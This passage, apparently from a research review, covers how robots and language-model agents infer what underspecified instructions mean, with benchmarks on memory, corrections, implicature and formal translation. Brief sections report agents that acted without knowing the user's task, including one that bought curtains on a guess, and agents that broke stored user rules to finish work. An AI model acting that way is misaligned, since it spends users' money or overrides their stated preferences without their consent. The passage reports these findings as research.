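The expected-cost rule gives no value to waiting or looking around to learn more, because it averages costs that each assume one particular goal, as if the robot will know the goal after its next action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over the robot's future beliefs instead. They also note that listing every goal, plan and command becomes impractical when there are many.

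### HandMeThat

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum) is a much larger test, with 10,000 episodes and typically more than 200 movable objects per scene. The robot watches a simulated person work towards a hidden goal and then receives a request. For example, someone who has moved fruit from the fridge to the countertop asks for "that one on the table", meaning the knife.

The episodes have four levels of difficulty. Level 1 requests are unambiguous. Level 2 requires the robot to infer the person's goal, and level 3 also requires it to reason about her wording. At level 4, the available information isn't enough to determine what she is asking for.

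In their later study, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Wan and colleagues trained small neural networks on these tasks. One network predicted the robot's actions directly. Another first predicted what the person wanted the robot to do and then planned the actions. A third also predicted which part of her own plan she needed help with. The table shows success rates in percent, with every object visible:

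| Level | People | "Same kind as before" | Direct | Request first | Her plan, then request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 89 | 72 |
| 2 | 80 | 64 | 55 | 74 | 74 |
| 3 | 40 | 39 | 36 | 52 | 52 |
| 4 | 30 | 29 | 38 | 43 | 51 |

Predicting the request as a first step raised the success rate at every level, to an average of 64.5%. Also predicting the user's plan helped only at level 4 and lowered the success rate at level 1, where the request was already clear.

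The second column shows results for a hand-written rule that guesses an object of the same kind as those the person has just handled. The rule has direct access to the simulator's description of the objects and does not infer a goal, but it nearly matches human performance at levels 3 and 4. The two networks that first predicted the request beat people at both levels, probably because they had learned which requests the simulator tends to generate.

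The simulated speaker is also unusual in that she chooses her words using an RSA model with ten rounds of reasoning, far more than people seem to use, and assumes that the robot already knows her goal. As a result, the robot can't resolve some level 3 requests from what it has seen, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, so failure at that level isn't good evidence that it would misunderstand a real person.

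### When the robot mishears

A speaker's recent actions can also help clarify misheard words. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SIFToM*, combined the inverse planning of CLIPS with speech recognition. In their demonstration, a man puts a bowl and milk on the table and asks for the cereal box, but background noise causes the software to transcribe "CD box". The robot fetches the cereal because there is no CD in sight, cereal fits what he is doing, and "cereal box" sounds similar enough to the transcription.

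A larger test used 3,080 recordings of household instructions, most with added noise, accents or mispronounced words. SIFToM identified the right task in 74% of trials, compared with 64% for a system that relied on the transcript alone and 80% for people. Both systems used the same transcripts, so better speech recognition can't explain the difference between them. On 36 videos of someone making breakfast with a real robot, SIFToM was right 83% of the time, and people were always right.

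However, SIFToM uses the person's actions only if the transcript doesn't give a task the robot can do with high enough confidence. If someone making a salad asks for a tomato and the software confidently transcribes the word as "potato", the robot will fetch a potato if there is one in the kitchen.

### What the last instruction leaves behind

HandMeThat has one instruction per episode, but a person who works with a robot for an hour gives many, and the later ones often make no sense alone. Suppose she begins with "Put the small blue cup on the top shelf, gently." These are three ways to continue:

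| Next instruction | Carried over | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| "Now dry it" | The cup | Whether "it" is the cup or the shelf |
| "Now the bowl" | The action and the destination | Whether to be gentle again |
| "And another one" | The kind of object, the action and the destination | Any cup, a blue cup or a small blue cup |

The pronoun "it" refers to an object, while "another one" refers to a different object that fits the earlier description. To interpret "another one", a translator needs to keep the wording of the first instruction as well as its formula. For example, if t(1) means "cup 1 is on the top shelf", the formula F t(1) leaves out the words "small" and "blue".

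"Now the bowl" is an ellipsis, a sentence that leaves out words the listener can recover. The missing shelf works as a default, a setting that stays in force until someone changes it. How strongly the robot should rely on it depends on what the speaker would have said if she had wanted a different shelf. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that she wants the same one. If she does, she leaves it unsaid with probability 0.9, and if she doesn't, with probability 0.1. The probability of the same shelf is then

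(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95

If she gave the first instruction yesterday, she may have forgotten it and not realise she needs to mention a change. If that raises the 0.1 to 0.5, the result falls to 0.81. A default therefore weakens with time even if nothing in the room has changed.

Whether a setting carries over to other rooms also depends on why she chose it. If she has the robot vacuum the bedroom quietly because a baby is asleep, it should vacuum the hall outside quietly too. If she chose the setting because the bedroom has a delicate carpet that needs low suction, it applies only in the bedroom.

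The household tests of CLIPS include ten problems with more than one instruction. In one scenario, a person is setting out drinks for one, two or three people. She may want wine, wine with cheese and forks, juice, or juice with cupcakes and forks, so there are twelve possible goals. She says, "Could you find two glasses?" and later, "Get some forks as well." If she has asked for all the glasses she needs, the first instruction leaves the four goals for two people. The second leaves the two that include forks, and both need two forks, so the robot can tell how many to get. If she has also taken out a bottle of wine, the only goal left is wine with cheese and forks for two, and the robot can tell that she will need cheese.

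An assistant can infer how many forks "some forks" means from "two glasses" because both instructions serve the same goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with a literal listener that interpreted each instruction separately and then merged the results, so it could not use the number in one instruction to interpret the other. Over all 25 household problems, including those with one instruction, the literal listener's plans included 70% of the right assistance, and CLIPS's plans included all of it.

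### "No, the other shelf"

A correction combines an instruction with evidence that the previous interpretation was wrong. Suppose a bookcase has three shelves and the owner tells the robot, "Put the mug on the shelf." The robot thinks she most likely means the middle one and puts the mug there, but she says, "No, the other shelf."

"No" removes the middle shelf. Scaling up the other two would give 0.6 for the top and 0.4 for the bottom. But "the other" suggests that she is thinking of only two shelves, perhaps because books fill the bottom one. If she wanted the bottom, she would more likely say so. With invented numbers:

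| Shelf she wants | Before the correction | Chance that she says "No, the other shelf" | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Top | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Bottom | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The zero is justified only if she saw which shelf the robot put the mug on. From across the room, she might have mistaken the middle shelf for the bottom one, in which case she could have wanted the middle shelf all along. Her reaction to the robot's choice is evidence of what she wants, though the choice itself is not.

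The robot now knows fairly well where this mug goes, but not how far the correction extends. She may mean only this mug or every mug, and she may mean it for now, for today while guests are in the house, or for good. Let s(i) mean "the robot is putting mug i on a shelf" and t(i) "mug i is on the top shelf", where this mug is number 1. Four of the possibilities are:

| Scope | Formula |
|---|---|
| This mug, this once | F t(1) |
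| This mug, always | F t(1) ∧ G(s(1) → t(1)) |
| Every mug, today | F t(1), and (s(i) → t(i)) W midnight for every mug i |
| Every mug, always | F t(1), and G(s(i) → t(i)) for every mug i |

(W is the weak "until", so the third rule lapses at midnight.) All four formulas require the robot to move the mug to the top shelf now. The owner sees it do so and is satisfied, but can't tell from this whether the robot has stored the right scope.

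The more likely a user is to object to a mistake, the stronger the evidence her silence gives about what she meant. Suppose she tells a robot to put a mug on the top shelf, and she is equally likely to mean "this mug" or "every mug". The next day the robot puts a different mug on the middle shelf, and she says nothing. If she would have objected with probability 0.7 had she meant every mug, her silence lowers the probability of that reading from 0.5 to 0.3 / 1.3, or 0.23. If she would have objected with probability only 0.1, it falls to 0.9 / 1.9, or 0.47.

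The lower figure may be closer to how people treat software. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of people who use conversational agents, rarely gave feedback beyond correcting the task at hand. Some found it hard to explain why a response was wrong, and one didn't often give AI systems feedback. Designers can't expect users to say how broadly a correction applies, or to repeat it until the system gets that right.

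A rule that is too narrow is also easier for the owner to discover than one that is too broad. If the robot stores too narrow a rule, it repeats a mistake she has already corrected, and she will probably recognise it. A rule that is too broad changes how the robot handles objects she never mentioned, and she may not connect this with something she said weeks ago.

### Storing corrections

MemPrompt (2022) stored cases in which GPT-3 had misunderstood a user, along with the user's clarification, and added that clarification to the prompt when a similar question came up. TidyBot (2023), a robot that puts household objects away, used a language model to turn a few examples of one person's habits into general rules, such as putting light-coloured clothes in a drawer. DROC (2023) used a language model to extract reusable knowledge from spoken corrections to a robot arm and retrieve it for similar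 tasks. In all three systems, the scope of a correction or example is a guess based on similarity or on a language model's generalisation.

More recent designs make explicit how widely a correction applies. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for agents, sorts the corrections it finds in a conversation by whether they apply to the current task, to one kind of situation or over the long term. It does not permanently store those that apply only to the current task.

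But a stored correction is useful only if the agent follows it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, studied this with records of people correcting coding agents, for example by telling them to delete temporary files before finishing. They wrote 19 new tasks in which 29 such preferences applied but the prompt didn't mention them. They gave six models the earlier corrections in different forms:

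| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain English | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain English | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, and checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Selecting the relevant rules made almost no difference, so clutter in the prompt wasn't the main problem. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. The last row adds both explicit conditions and checks, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. With only 29 preferences, small differences in the table mean little.

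TellOnce automates the last row. It infers a rule from a correction, including where the rule applies and what the exceptions are. It then tests the agent's later work against the rule if it can construct a reliable check. If the scope remains unclear, it doesn't activate the rule. The user may then have to repeat herself, but the agent won't apply a wrong rule everywhere. Later instructions override stored rules.

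In tests with simulated users, the agents learned from corrections on one set of tasks and then worked on new tasks without further corrections. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 100% of the applicable preferences without memory, 81.5% with the best competing method and 39.2% with TellOnce. On travel-planning tasks, it violated 15.6% with the best competing method and 12.6% with TellOnce, a difference smaller than the variation between simulated users. Each simulated user had a written profile that gave the conditions and exceptions for every preference, so there was always a right answer about when a correction applied, but real people may not have decided when theirs should apply.

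### Memories that have gone out of date

Even a correction with the right scope can become outdated when the reason for it disappears. Suppose the owner wanted mugs on the top shelf because of a toddler, and each month this reason has a 5% chance of no longer applying. After a year, the probability that it still applies is 0.95^12, or about 0.54. A formula that begins with G would still apply in full until someone deleted it.

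People seldom mention it when something they said earlier stops being true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks for advice about a broken leg. An assistant that then plans his commute shouldn't suggest cycling, even though he never said he had stopped.

They wrote 400 such cases, hid them in long conversation histories and tested each with three requests. The first asked directly whether the old fact still held. The second took the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one and simply asked for something that depended on them, such as a commute plan. In half the cases, the new evidence concerned the same thing as the old, such as a new address. In the other half it concerned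 something else, as with the leg and the bicycle. The table compares the best existing model with CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype. The figures are the percentages of acceptable answers:

| Request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same thing | Gemini 3.1 Pro, something else | CUPMem, same thing | CUPMem, something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the fact still holds | 92 | 69 | 91 | 89 |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30 | 14 | 78 | 75 |
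| Depends on the fact without mentioning it | 71 | 55 | 32 | 43 |

Gemini usually identified a memory as out of date when asked, but it often went along with requests based on the outdated information. Its overall score was 55.2%. Newer models may do better.

CUPMem checks each new piece of information against the memories it could affect and marks old ones as out of date before any request arrives. It scored 68.0% overall with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. But it did worse than Gemini on the third kind of request, which is the closest to an ordinary instruction.

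LightMem, another memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 68% of requests of the third kind, but 79% of the answers in those cases still failed. When LightMem stored new evidence, it marked only 3.3% of the conflicting old entries it had recalled as needing an update.

Some of the benchmark's cases are less clear than the broken leg. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in his boot during constant dry heat. The assistant is supposed to conclude that he no longer lives in Portland, but he could be on holiday. A broken leg also heals, so deleting the cycling habit from memory would cause a different mistake in a few months. CUPMem keeps outdated memories as history instead of deleting them. *PACMI* (2026), another study of outdated memories, similarly doesn't count it as an error if an agent uses an old memory to answer a question about the past.

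### Preferences in the wrong situation

A preference can also be current but not apply. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same request and remembered preference, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. The other might involve a gift for someone else or a lack of money.

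The models got both situations right in 24% to 66% of the pairs when they chose from four prepared replies, but in only 3.6% to 18.3% when they wrote their own answers. In 71% to 92% of the pairs, they followed the preference in both situations. Shortening the list of memories from 16 to 5 didn't solve the problem. A stricter prompt reduced the misuse of preferences in the multiple-choice version but changed the written answers less.

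In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In the second, his wristband has only enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee from the prepared replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told him to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop, which counted as a failure. Someone who drinks only one kind of coffee might well agree with that advice, so part of the low score probably reflects strict marking. Even implicit reliance on the preference counted as a failure in situations that called for setting it aside. Lu and colleagues also excluded pairs in which the model offered one option for each situation.

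*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) has models judge whether a remembered preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. For the mug, a preference that only supports the answer would raise the prior probability of the top shelf, but an instruction such as "Put it where I can reach it" could still outweigh the preference. If the robot has stored the correction as G(s(1) → t(1)), the preference always dominates, even when the owner has a broken arm and can't reach the top shelf.

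## How language models use context

An RSA model keeps the literal meaning, the alternatives and the prior separate, so a designer can inspect and change each one. A language model has no such parts. It receives the instruction u, the state s and the history h as one long text and continues that text with an output y, which may be a formula, an action or an answer. The output consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, and its probability is

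P(y | u, s, h) = P(y₁ | u, s, h) × P(y₂ | y₁, u, s, h) × …

Training adjusts the network until it predicts continuations of text well. This doesn't require the network to infer what the words literally mean or what else the speaker could have said.

A language model may still get the right answer. Suppose its training text contained many scenes like the table with the blue cup, the blue bowl and the green cup, and people who said "Bring the blue one" meant the cup 60% of the time. The best prediction is then a 0.60 probability that the speaker means the blue cup, which is also the posterior of the RSA listener at α = 1. The model could reach this prediction by simulating a speaker or by learning which objects tend to go with which words.

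*When Contextual Inference Fails* distinguishes systems that separate literal and contextual meaning by design, such as RSA, from networks that learn both together. The difference matters most when the system makes a wrong inference. If an RSA listener wrongly assumes that the owner expects it to know about the soup, a designer can remove the soup from L0. With a language model, the designer can only reword the prompt and see whether the output changes.

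### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the language model writes the specification directly. In *LTLCodeGen* (2025), a robot first explores a building and makes a map that labels what it finds. A language model then turns an instruction into an LTL formula over those labels, and a planner computes a route. In *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* (2025), the model turns requests like "Bring me the supplies from the courtyard" into goals in PDDL, a language for planning problems, using symbols from a three-dimensional map of objects and places. The context can influence every part of a specification written this way, but the result doesn't show which parts came from the user.

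A system can also list several readings before it chooses. Fushimi and colleagues do this with grammatical analyses. Tsvilodub and colleagues do it with Grice's maxims. Their program prompts a language model to identify which maxims an utterance seems to break, generates interpretations that would explain the breach, and picks one. A designer can at least read the list and notice that patrolling is missing.

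In the third arrangement, the language model only scores wording, as it does in CLIPS, and a separate planner deals with goals and plans. The surroundings can't distort the language model's estimate because they affect the posterior through the planner instead. However, someone has to list the goals beforehand and supply a planner that can handle them.

### One command, four prompts

The woman at the front door can show what context should do to a translation. Suppose a translator receives "Check the kitchen and the bedroom" with four different prompts. The state description says that she is carrying a suitcase and that her calendar shows a fortnight away. The history says that on her last trip she told the robot, "Once a day is enough." I­n the formulas, n means "it is midnight", o means "the owner is at home", and X x means that x is true at the next moment. These are the formulas a good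 translator should write, worked out by hand:

| Added to the command | Formula |
|---|---|
| Nothing | F k ∧ F b |
| History only | F k ∧ F b |
| State only | G F k ∧ G F b |
| State and history | G((n ∧ ¬o) → X(¬n U k)) ∧ G((n ∧ ¬o) → X(¬n U b)) |

The last formula requires that whenever she is away at midnight, the robot reaches each room by the following midnight. The history and the state together determine how often the robot should go round, which the patrol formula left open. The history has no effect without the state, because her remark was about trips and only the state suggests that she is going on one.

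The formula in the last row also needs two propositions, n and o, that the sentence doesn't mention. If the translator's vocabulary contains only k and b, it can't write this formula, however well it interprets what she means.

More context also creates more ways to go wrong. A translator might reasonably try to end the rounds when she returns by writing

(n → X(¬n U k)) W o

with the same for b. But she is still at home when she speaks, so o is true at the first moment. The weak "until" is then satisfied at once, and the robot never has to visit either room. The version in the table avoids this, but it also applies to every later trip, which she didn't ask for. Both formulas are consistent, and both rule out some behaviour, so a program that checks only for those properties would pass them.

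### What context adds in existing translators

Recent translators take context as input, but mostly use it to look up what terms mean. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) takes a requirement, the name of its domain (such as aerospace) and a definition of each proposition. Without the definitions, a system can't determine whether p or q stands for "obstacle detection active". A neural network rewrites the requirement in a restricted English that mirrors linear temporal logic, a fixed program converts this into a formula, and a checker rejects formulas that contradict themselves or are always true.

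Quansah and Bonnah measured what each component contributes by removing it. The full system produced a formula equivalent to the reference for 27.8% of the test requirements, compared with 19.3% without the definitions. The share of well-formed outputs hardly changed, from 93.7% to 92.8%, so the definitions mainly helped the translator get the meaning right rather than the syntax.

In a sample of 100 wrong formulas that had passed the checker, only 9 were failures to use the context. Another 41 had an operator applied to the wrong part of the sentence, and 28 confused operators such as U and W. The checker missed 71.6% of all errors, so more than half of the system's outputs passed the checker but were wrong. The general-purpose models in the comparison did worse, at 15.4% or less, but they date from 2024.

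A description of the surroundings can even hurt. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, asked language models to match phrases to the official names of actions and objects in three simulated settings. In the warehouse, for instance, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" should become search(wine_glass). One prompt had nine worked examples from all three settings. The other had the full description of one setting and three examples from it. The table shows the percentage of phrases matched correctly, with the nine-example prompt first:

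| Model | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.9 → 76.7 | 69.5 → 37.3 | 18.3 → 13.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.3 → 66.7 | 66.5 → 44.8 | 18.4 → 23.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.3 → 68.6 | 67.4 → 27.9 | 23.8 → 34.4 |

Scores were lower with the description in six of the nine cases. It helped the two newer models in the warehouse, where people's words differ most from the official names. But the prompts also differ in the number and origin of their examples, so the drops may come from having fewer examples rather than from the description.

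The same group did much better with a smaller network in *GinSign* (2025). GinSign receives a list of everything the system can refer to, sorted by type. It first picks the action, then chooses only among objects of a type that the action allows. If the action is "deliver", the candidates are items and locations. GinSign got 93% to 98% of whole formulas right across the three settings, compared with 39% to 74% for Lang2LTL. Both got the logical structure right every time, so the difference came entirely from matching phrases to names. English and colleagues didn't test GinSign without the list, and it could hardly work without one. The benchmark's sentences also all come from 43 templates, which real users don't follow.

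None of these three experiments tests how the suitcase affects the interpretation. The context specifies what the symbols mean or which objects exist, and every sentence has one correct formula. A test of the front-door case would keep the words and the propositions the same and change only the state or the history, so that the correct formula changes.

### Implicature benchmarks

Most evidence about whether language models understand what speakers leave unsaid comes from reading tests. Ruis and colleagues found in 2023 that models handled implicatures better after being tuned to follow instructions, and that a few worked examples in the prompt helped. That year, Hu and colleagues also gave models short stories and asked what a character had meant.

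Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) used 520 of these multiple-choice questions in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* to test what they call Gricean prompting. The prompt summarises Grice's theory and tells the model to reason using it before answering. In one question, a woman calls her fiancé innocent and her father replies, "Undoubtedly, as innocent as a saint." The right answer is that her father thinks she is wrong about her fiancé.

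Gricean prompting raised every model's accuracy by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts. GPT-4o scored above the human average from the earlier study. Accuracy improved most on irony. The gains were smaller but consistent on indirect speech, the category closest to instructions, in which a character hints that someone should do something.

Part of the benefit of naming a theory in the prompt comes from something other than the theory's content. As one control, Sato and colleagues invented a theory called Distance Primacy Pragmatics, which holds that the meaning of an utterance depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are standing. No control beat the full summary of Grice, but when the prompt named a theory without explaining it, the invented one often did better than Grice. These results complicate the conclusion that the models know how to reason about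 speakers and need only a reminder.

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined their Gricean program's intermediate steps as well as its answers. The program was more accurate than the baseline and than versions without the maxims on both datasets. But it marked nearly every maxim as broken, while people were much more reluctant to do so. A version that replaced the maxims with informal assumptions matched human responses about as well. The program therefore often explained its answers differently than people would.

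The format of a question can affect which of Grice's conversational maxims a language model handles well. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) describes a Korean study in which models did well on Quality (being truthful) and badly on Relation (being relevant) when they chose among given answers. When they answered in their own words, the pattern reversed.

This is still true of recent models. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studies how "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, affects whether it interprets "some" as "some but not all" and "or" as "one or the other but not both". Overall, it finds that thinking makes reasoning models read these words more literally, but the two Claude models it tested did not consistently follow this pattern. On yes-or-no questions, thinking made both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to infer "not all" or "not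 both". When the models had three answers to choose from, thinking made Sonnet less likely to do so and had little effect on Opus.

Much of Sonnet's increase came from a growing tendency to answer "yes". The tendency appeared even when the researchers left out the utterance, so it can't have come from reasoning about the speaker's words. When they reversed the question, the apparent gain became a loss. Opus did shift slightly towards the inference whichever way the question was put.

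The study also cites results from ImplicatureX, a benchmark by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recognised every textbook "some, so not all" inference with thinking turned off and 80% with it on. That success evidently doesn't carry over to natural conversation, where the model recognised only 42% of implicatures with thinking off and 38% with it on.

A more literal reading of a command isn't always worse. These benchmarks count "not both" as the pragmatic reading of "or", but that reading is often wrong for an instruction such as "Take out the trash or wash the dishes."

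### Acting on "xxxx"

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's actions depend on the instruction. They took 400 moments from the middle of recorded tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving the earlier actions, the current observation and the available actions unchanged. The prompt asked for some analysis followed by either an action or a question for the user, so the agent could ask what the task was.

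The moments came from ALFWorld, the text-based household; ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each of five models responded ten times to each moment. The table shows how often they went ahead with an action, in percent:

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
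| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

The lower rates in ScienceWorld may be partly due to a built-in command that displays the task. Liu and colleagues counted using this command as a request for information, and across all models it was more common than asking the user.

The agents acted most readily when the next step was obvious from the context. For example, if an agent in ALFWorld has picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe, the next step is to open the safe. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses in such cases, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

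Some models noted that the task was missing but acted anyway. DeepSeek acted 960 times in WebShop, and in 920 cases it wrote in its analysis that the requirements were unknown. Another language model labelled the responses and judged that all 920 actions depended on those same requirements. In one example, Qwen3.5-Plus was shown a page for curtains on which the previous action had selected grey. It wrote that the user's goal wasn't stated, reasoned that the user must have wanted grey ("otherwise why click it?"), and bought the curtains.

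That reasoning has some basis, because the recorded click came from an agent that had seen the task and was therefore evidence of what the user wanted. In normal use, though, an agent may have picked grey as a guess. Later treating that click as evidence of the user's taste would be a mistake, one that CLIPS avoids by not counting the robot's own actions.

### What the instruction still does

Bayes' rule helps to tell whether the agents are at fault or guessing sensibly. The instruction "xxxx" is equally likely whatever the user wants, so P(u | r, s, h) is the same for every reading and the posterior equals the prior, P(r | s, h). A perfect Bayesian listener would therefore also fall back on the context. Whether it should act depends on how strongly the context favours one reading and how much harm a mistake would do. Opening a safe to look inside does little harm, but buying curtains for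 a user who could have told you the colour is much harder to defend. The high action rates show that the agents need no instruction to continue, but not that they would ignore a clear one.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on recorded tasks, then replaced the original instruction with one that made the recorded action wrong. For example, if the page shows several colours and the new instruction asks for red, the agent shouldn't select blue. In Bayesian terms, the old reading has a likelihood of zero given the new instruction, so its posterior probability is zero whatever its prior.

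As training went on, the models in most settings became more likely to repeat the old action, so context displaced the instruction it should have helped them interpret. Even training a model to restate the task first didn't fix this. In one case, a model holding a phone correctly wrote that the task was to put two phones in the safe, and then put the phone in a drawer.

The training examples are the likely cause. In a recording of a competent agent, the last few steps often predict the next one well enough that a network can learn to continue the sequence without using the task description. P(y | u, s, h) then moves closer to P(y | s, h). Liu and colleagues also found that the models' attention, the weight that a network gives to each part of its input, moved from the task description to the current observation. Attention is only indirect evidence, because later parts of the text can also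 carry information about the task, so the replacement test is stronger evidence. That test covered only fairly small models, of up to 32 billion parameters, and doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol would behave the same way.

Their remedy compares how well two different tasks predict the same recorded response. Let L(y | u, c) be the model's average prediction error on response y, given task u and the rest of the context c, and let u′ be a similar task with different requirements. The ratio is

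ρ = L(y | u′, c) / L(y | u, c)

A large ρ means the response fits the real task much better than the substitute. Training adds a penalty whenever ρ falls below its starting value. With Qwen3-8B, this raised average success on new kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%, and the model repeated unsuitable actions less often.

The substitute had to resemble the original. Randomly chosen tasks brought almost no improvement, perhaps because the response was already implausible under them.

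### Is this reasoning about the speaker?

The best argument that a language model takes the speaker into account starts from results. Three recent models resolved most of the underspecified instructions in *When Contextual Inference Fails* in the expected way, without examples. People don't write out alternatives and probabilities either, and relevance theory doesn't require them to. Bayes' rule specifies the right answers but not how to reach them. If a network gives those answers in every situation, including when the speaker is mistaken or careless, it would be pedantic to deny that it takes the speaker into account.

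But the results so far come mostly from situations where a much simpler rule gives the same answers. In the block-building task, the expected inference is that an unmentioned colour or number matches the last thing built, and a program could follow that rule without any notion of a speaker. A similar rule, "same kind as before", nearly matched people on the harder levels of HandMeThat. When researchers remove or change the speaker's words, some models answer much as before, including Sonnet on the yes-or-no questions and the fine-tuned agents with replaced tasks.

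The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that language models are good at predicting what usually follows from an instruction in a familiar context. This is enough for many household requests. Their predictions are least reliable when the speaker's words conflict with what the context suggests, or when the speaker knows less than the robot does.

The locked-door example can directly test whether a language model takes the speaker's knowledge into account. Two prompts give the same scene and command and differ only in whether the speaker knows that door C is locked. A Bayesian listener would choose door A only if she knows. A language model that chooses door A in both cases is using the lock as a fact about the hallway and ignoring how her knowledge of it affects her choice of words.

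## When the speaker is not as cooperative as assumed

A listener who interprets an instruction pragmatically assumes that the speaker chose her words with him in mind. He assumes she noticed the other objects present, considered how he would understand each word, and picked one that would get her what she wanted. People often don't do this. They may be tired, busy, speaking a second language, or very young.

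In the scene with the blue cup, the blue bowl and the green cup, a robot that assumes a careful speaker (α = 4) is 89% sure that "Bring the blue one" means the cup. If the owner instead picks any true description at random, she is as likely to say "blue" when she wants the blue cup as when she wants the bowl, so the robot's guess is right only half the time. A literal listener would be right just as often, but it would consider the two objects equally likely.

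Wrongly assuming a careful speaker can also lead the robot to a worse choice. Suppose the owner is holding a pan of soup and doesn't expect the robot to have noticed. A robot that assumes she chose her word carefully still gives the blue cup a probability of 0.74 and brings it. But if she picked the word at random, "blue" is no evidence for one blue object over the other, and the bowl has a probability of 0.75 because the soup makes it three times as likely as the cup. The robot is then right one time in four, whereas a literal listener that took the soup into account would be right three times in four.

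### Which mistake costs more

A designer who doesn't know how carefully people choose their words can make two mistakes. The robot may read too much into careless words or too little into careful ones. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared the two for robots that learn a person's objective from her behaviour. They distinguish two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

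- The literal human, H0, simply pursues her objective.
- The literal robot, R0, infers the objective on the assumption that the human is literal.
- The pedagogic human, H1, acts so as to teach the literal robot her objective.
- The pedagogic robot, R1, assumes that the human is pedagogic.

In one example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and must infer whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it's allowed. When someone takes the pavement, the pedagogic robot therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden. If the literal robot started with equal odds, it gives this a probability of only 2/3.

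Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human and a robot achieve together, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof has one step for each sign:

1. R1 is a *best response* to H1, which means that no other robot does better with a pedagogic human. R0 therefore can't.
2. H1 is an *improving response* to R0. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. She may be irrational in all sorts of ways, as long as her attempt to teach doesn't make things worse.
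3. R0 is a best response to H0, so R1 can't do better with a literal human.

All three steps also assume a common payoff, meaning that whatever is good for the human is equally good for the robot. Any of these assumptions can fail. A robot with a wrong prior or a wrong model of people doesn't give a best response, which undermines steps 1 and 3. Step 2 fails if a person's attempt to help backfires, for example if she points at a shelf instead of naming it and the robot's camera can't see the shelf.

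The proof also works at deeper levels of reasoning. Overestimating the speaker by one round never pays better than underestimating her by one round.

The two mismatched pairs in the ranking involve different humans, though, and a designer can choose only the robot. R1 is at least as good as R0 with a pedagogic human, while R0 is at least as good as R1 with a literal human. The ranking doesn't show which difference is larger, but the literal robot, R0, has the better worst case because U(H0, R1) is the lowest of the four utilities.

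The three objects on the table show how much the sizes can vary. Here the payoff is the probability that the robot brings the right object. The careful speaker has α = 4, the random speaker uses any true word, and a robot that can't decide tosses a coin.

| Speaker | Robot assumes | Without the soup | With the soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful speaker | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Careful | Random speaker | 0.81 | 0.84 |
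| Random | Random speaker | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Random | Careful speaker | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Both columns follow the ranking. Without the soup, assuming a careful speaker never reduces accuracy, so the only harm is overconfidence. With the soup, the assumption raises accuracy by 0.11 if the speaker is careful and lowers it by 0.20 if not, so it improves expected accuracy only if the chance that the speaker is careful exceeds about 0.65.

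### People who were trying to teach

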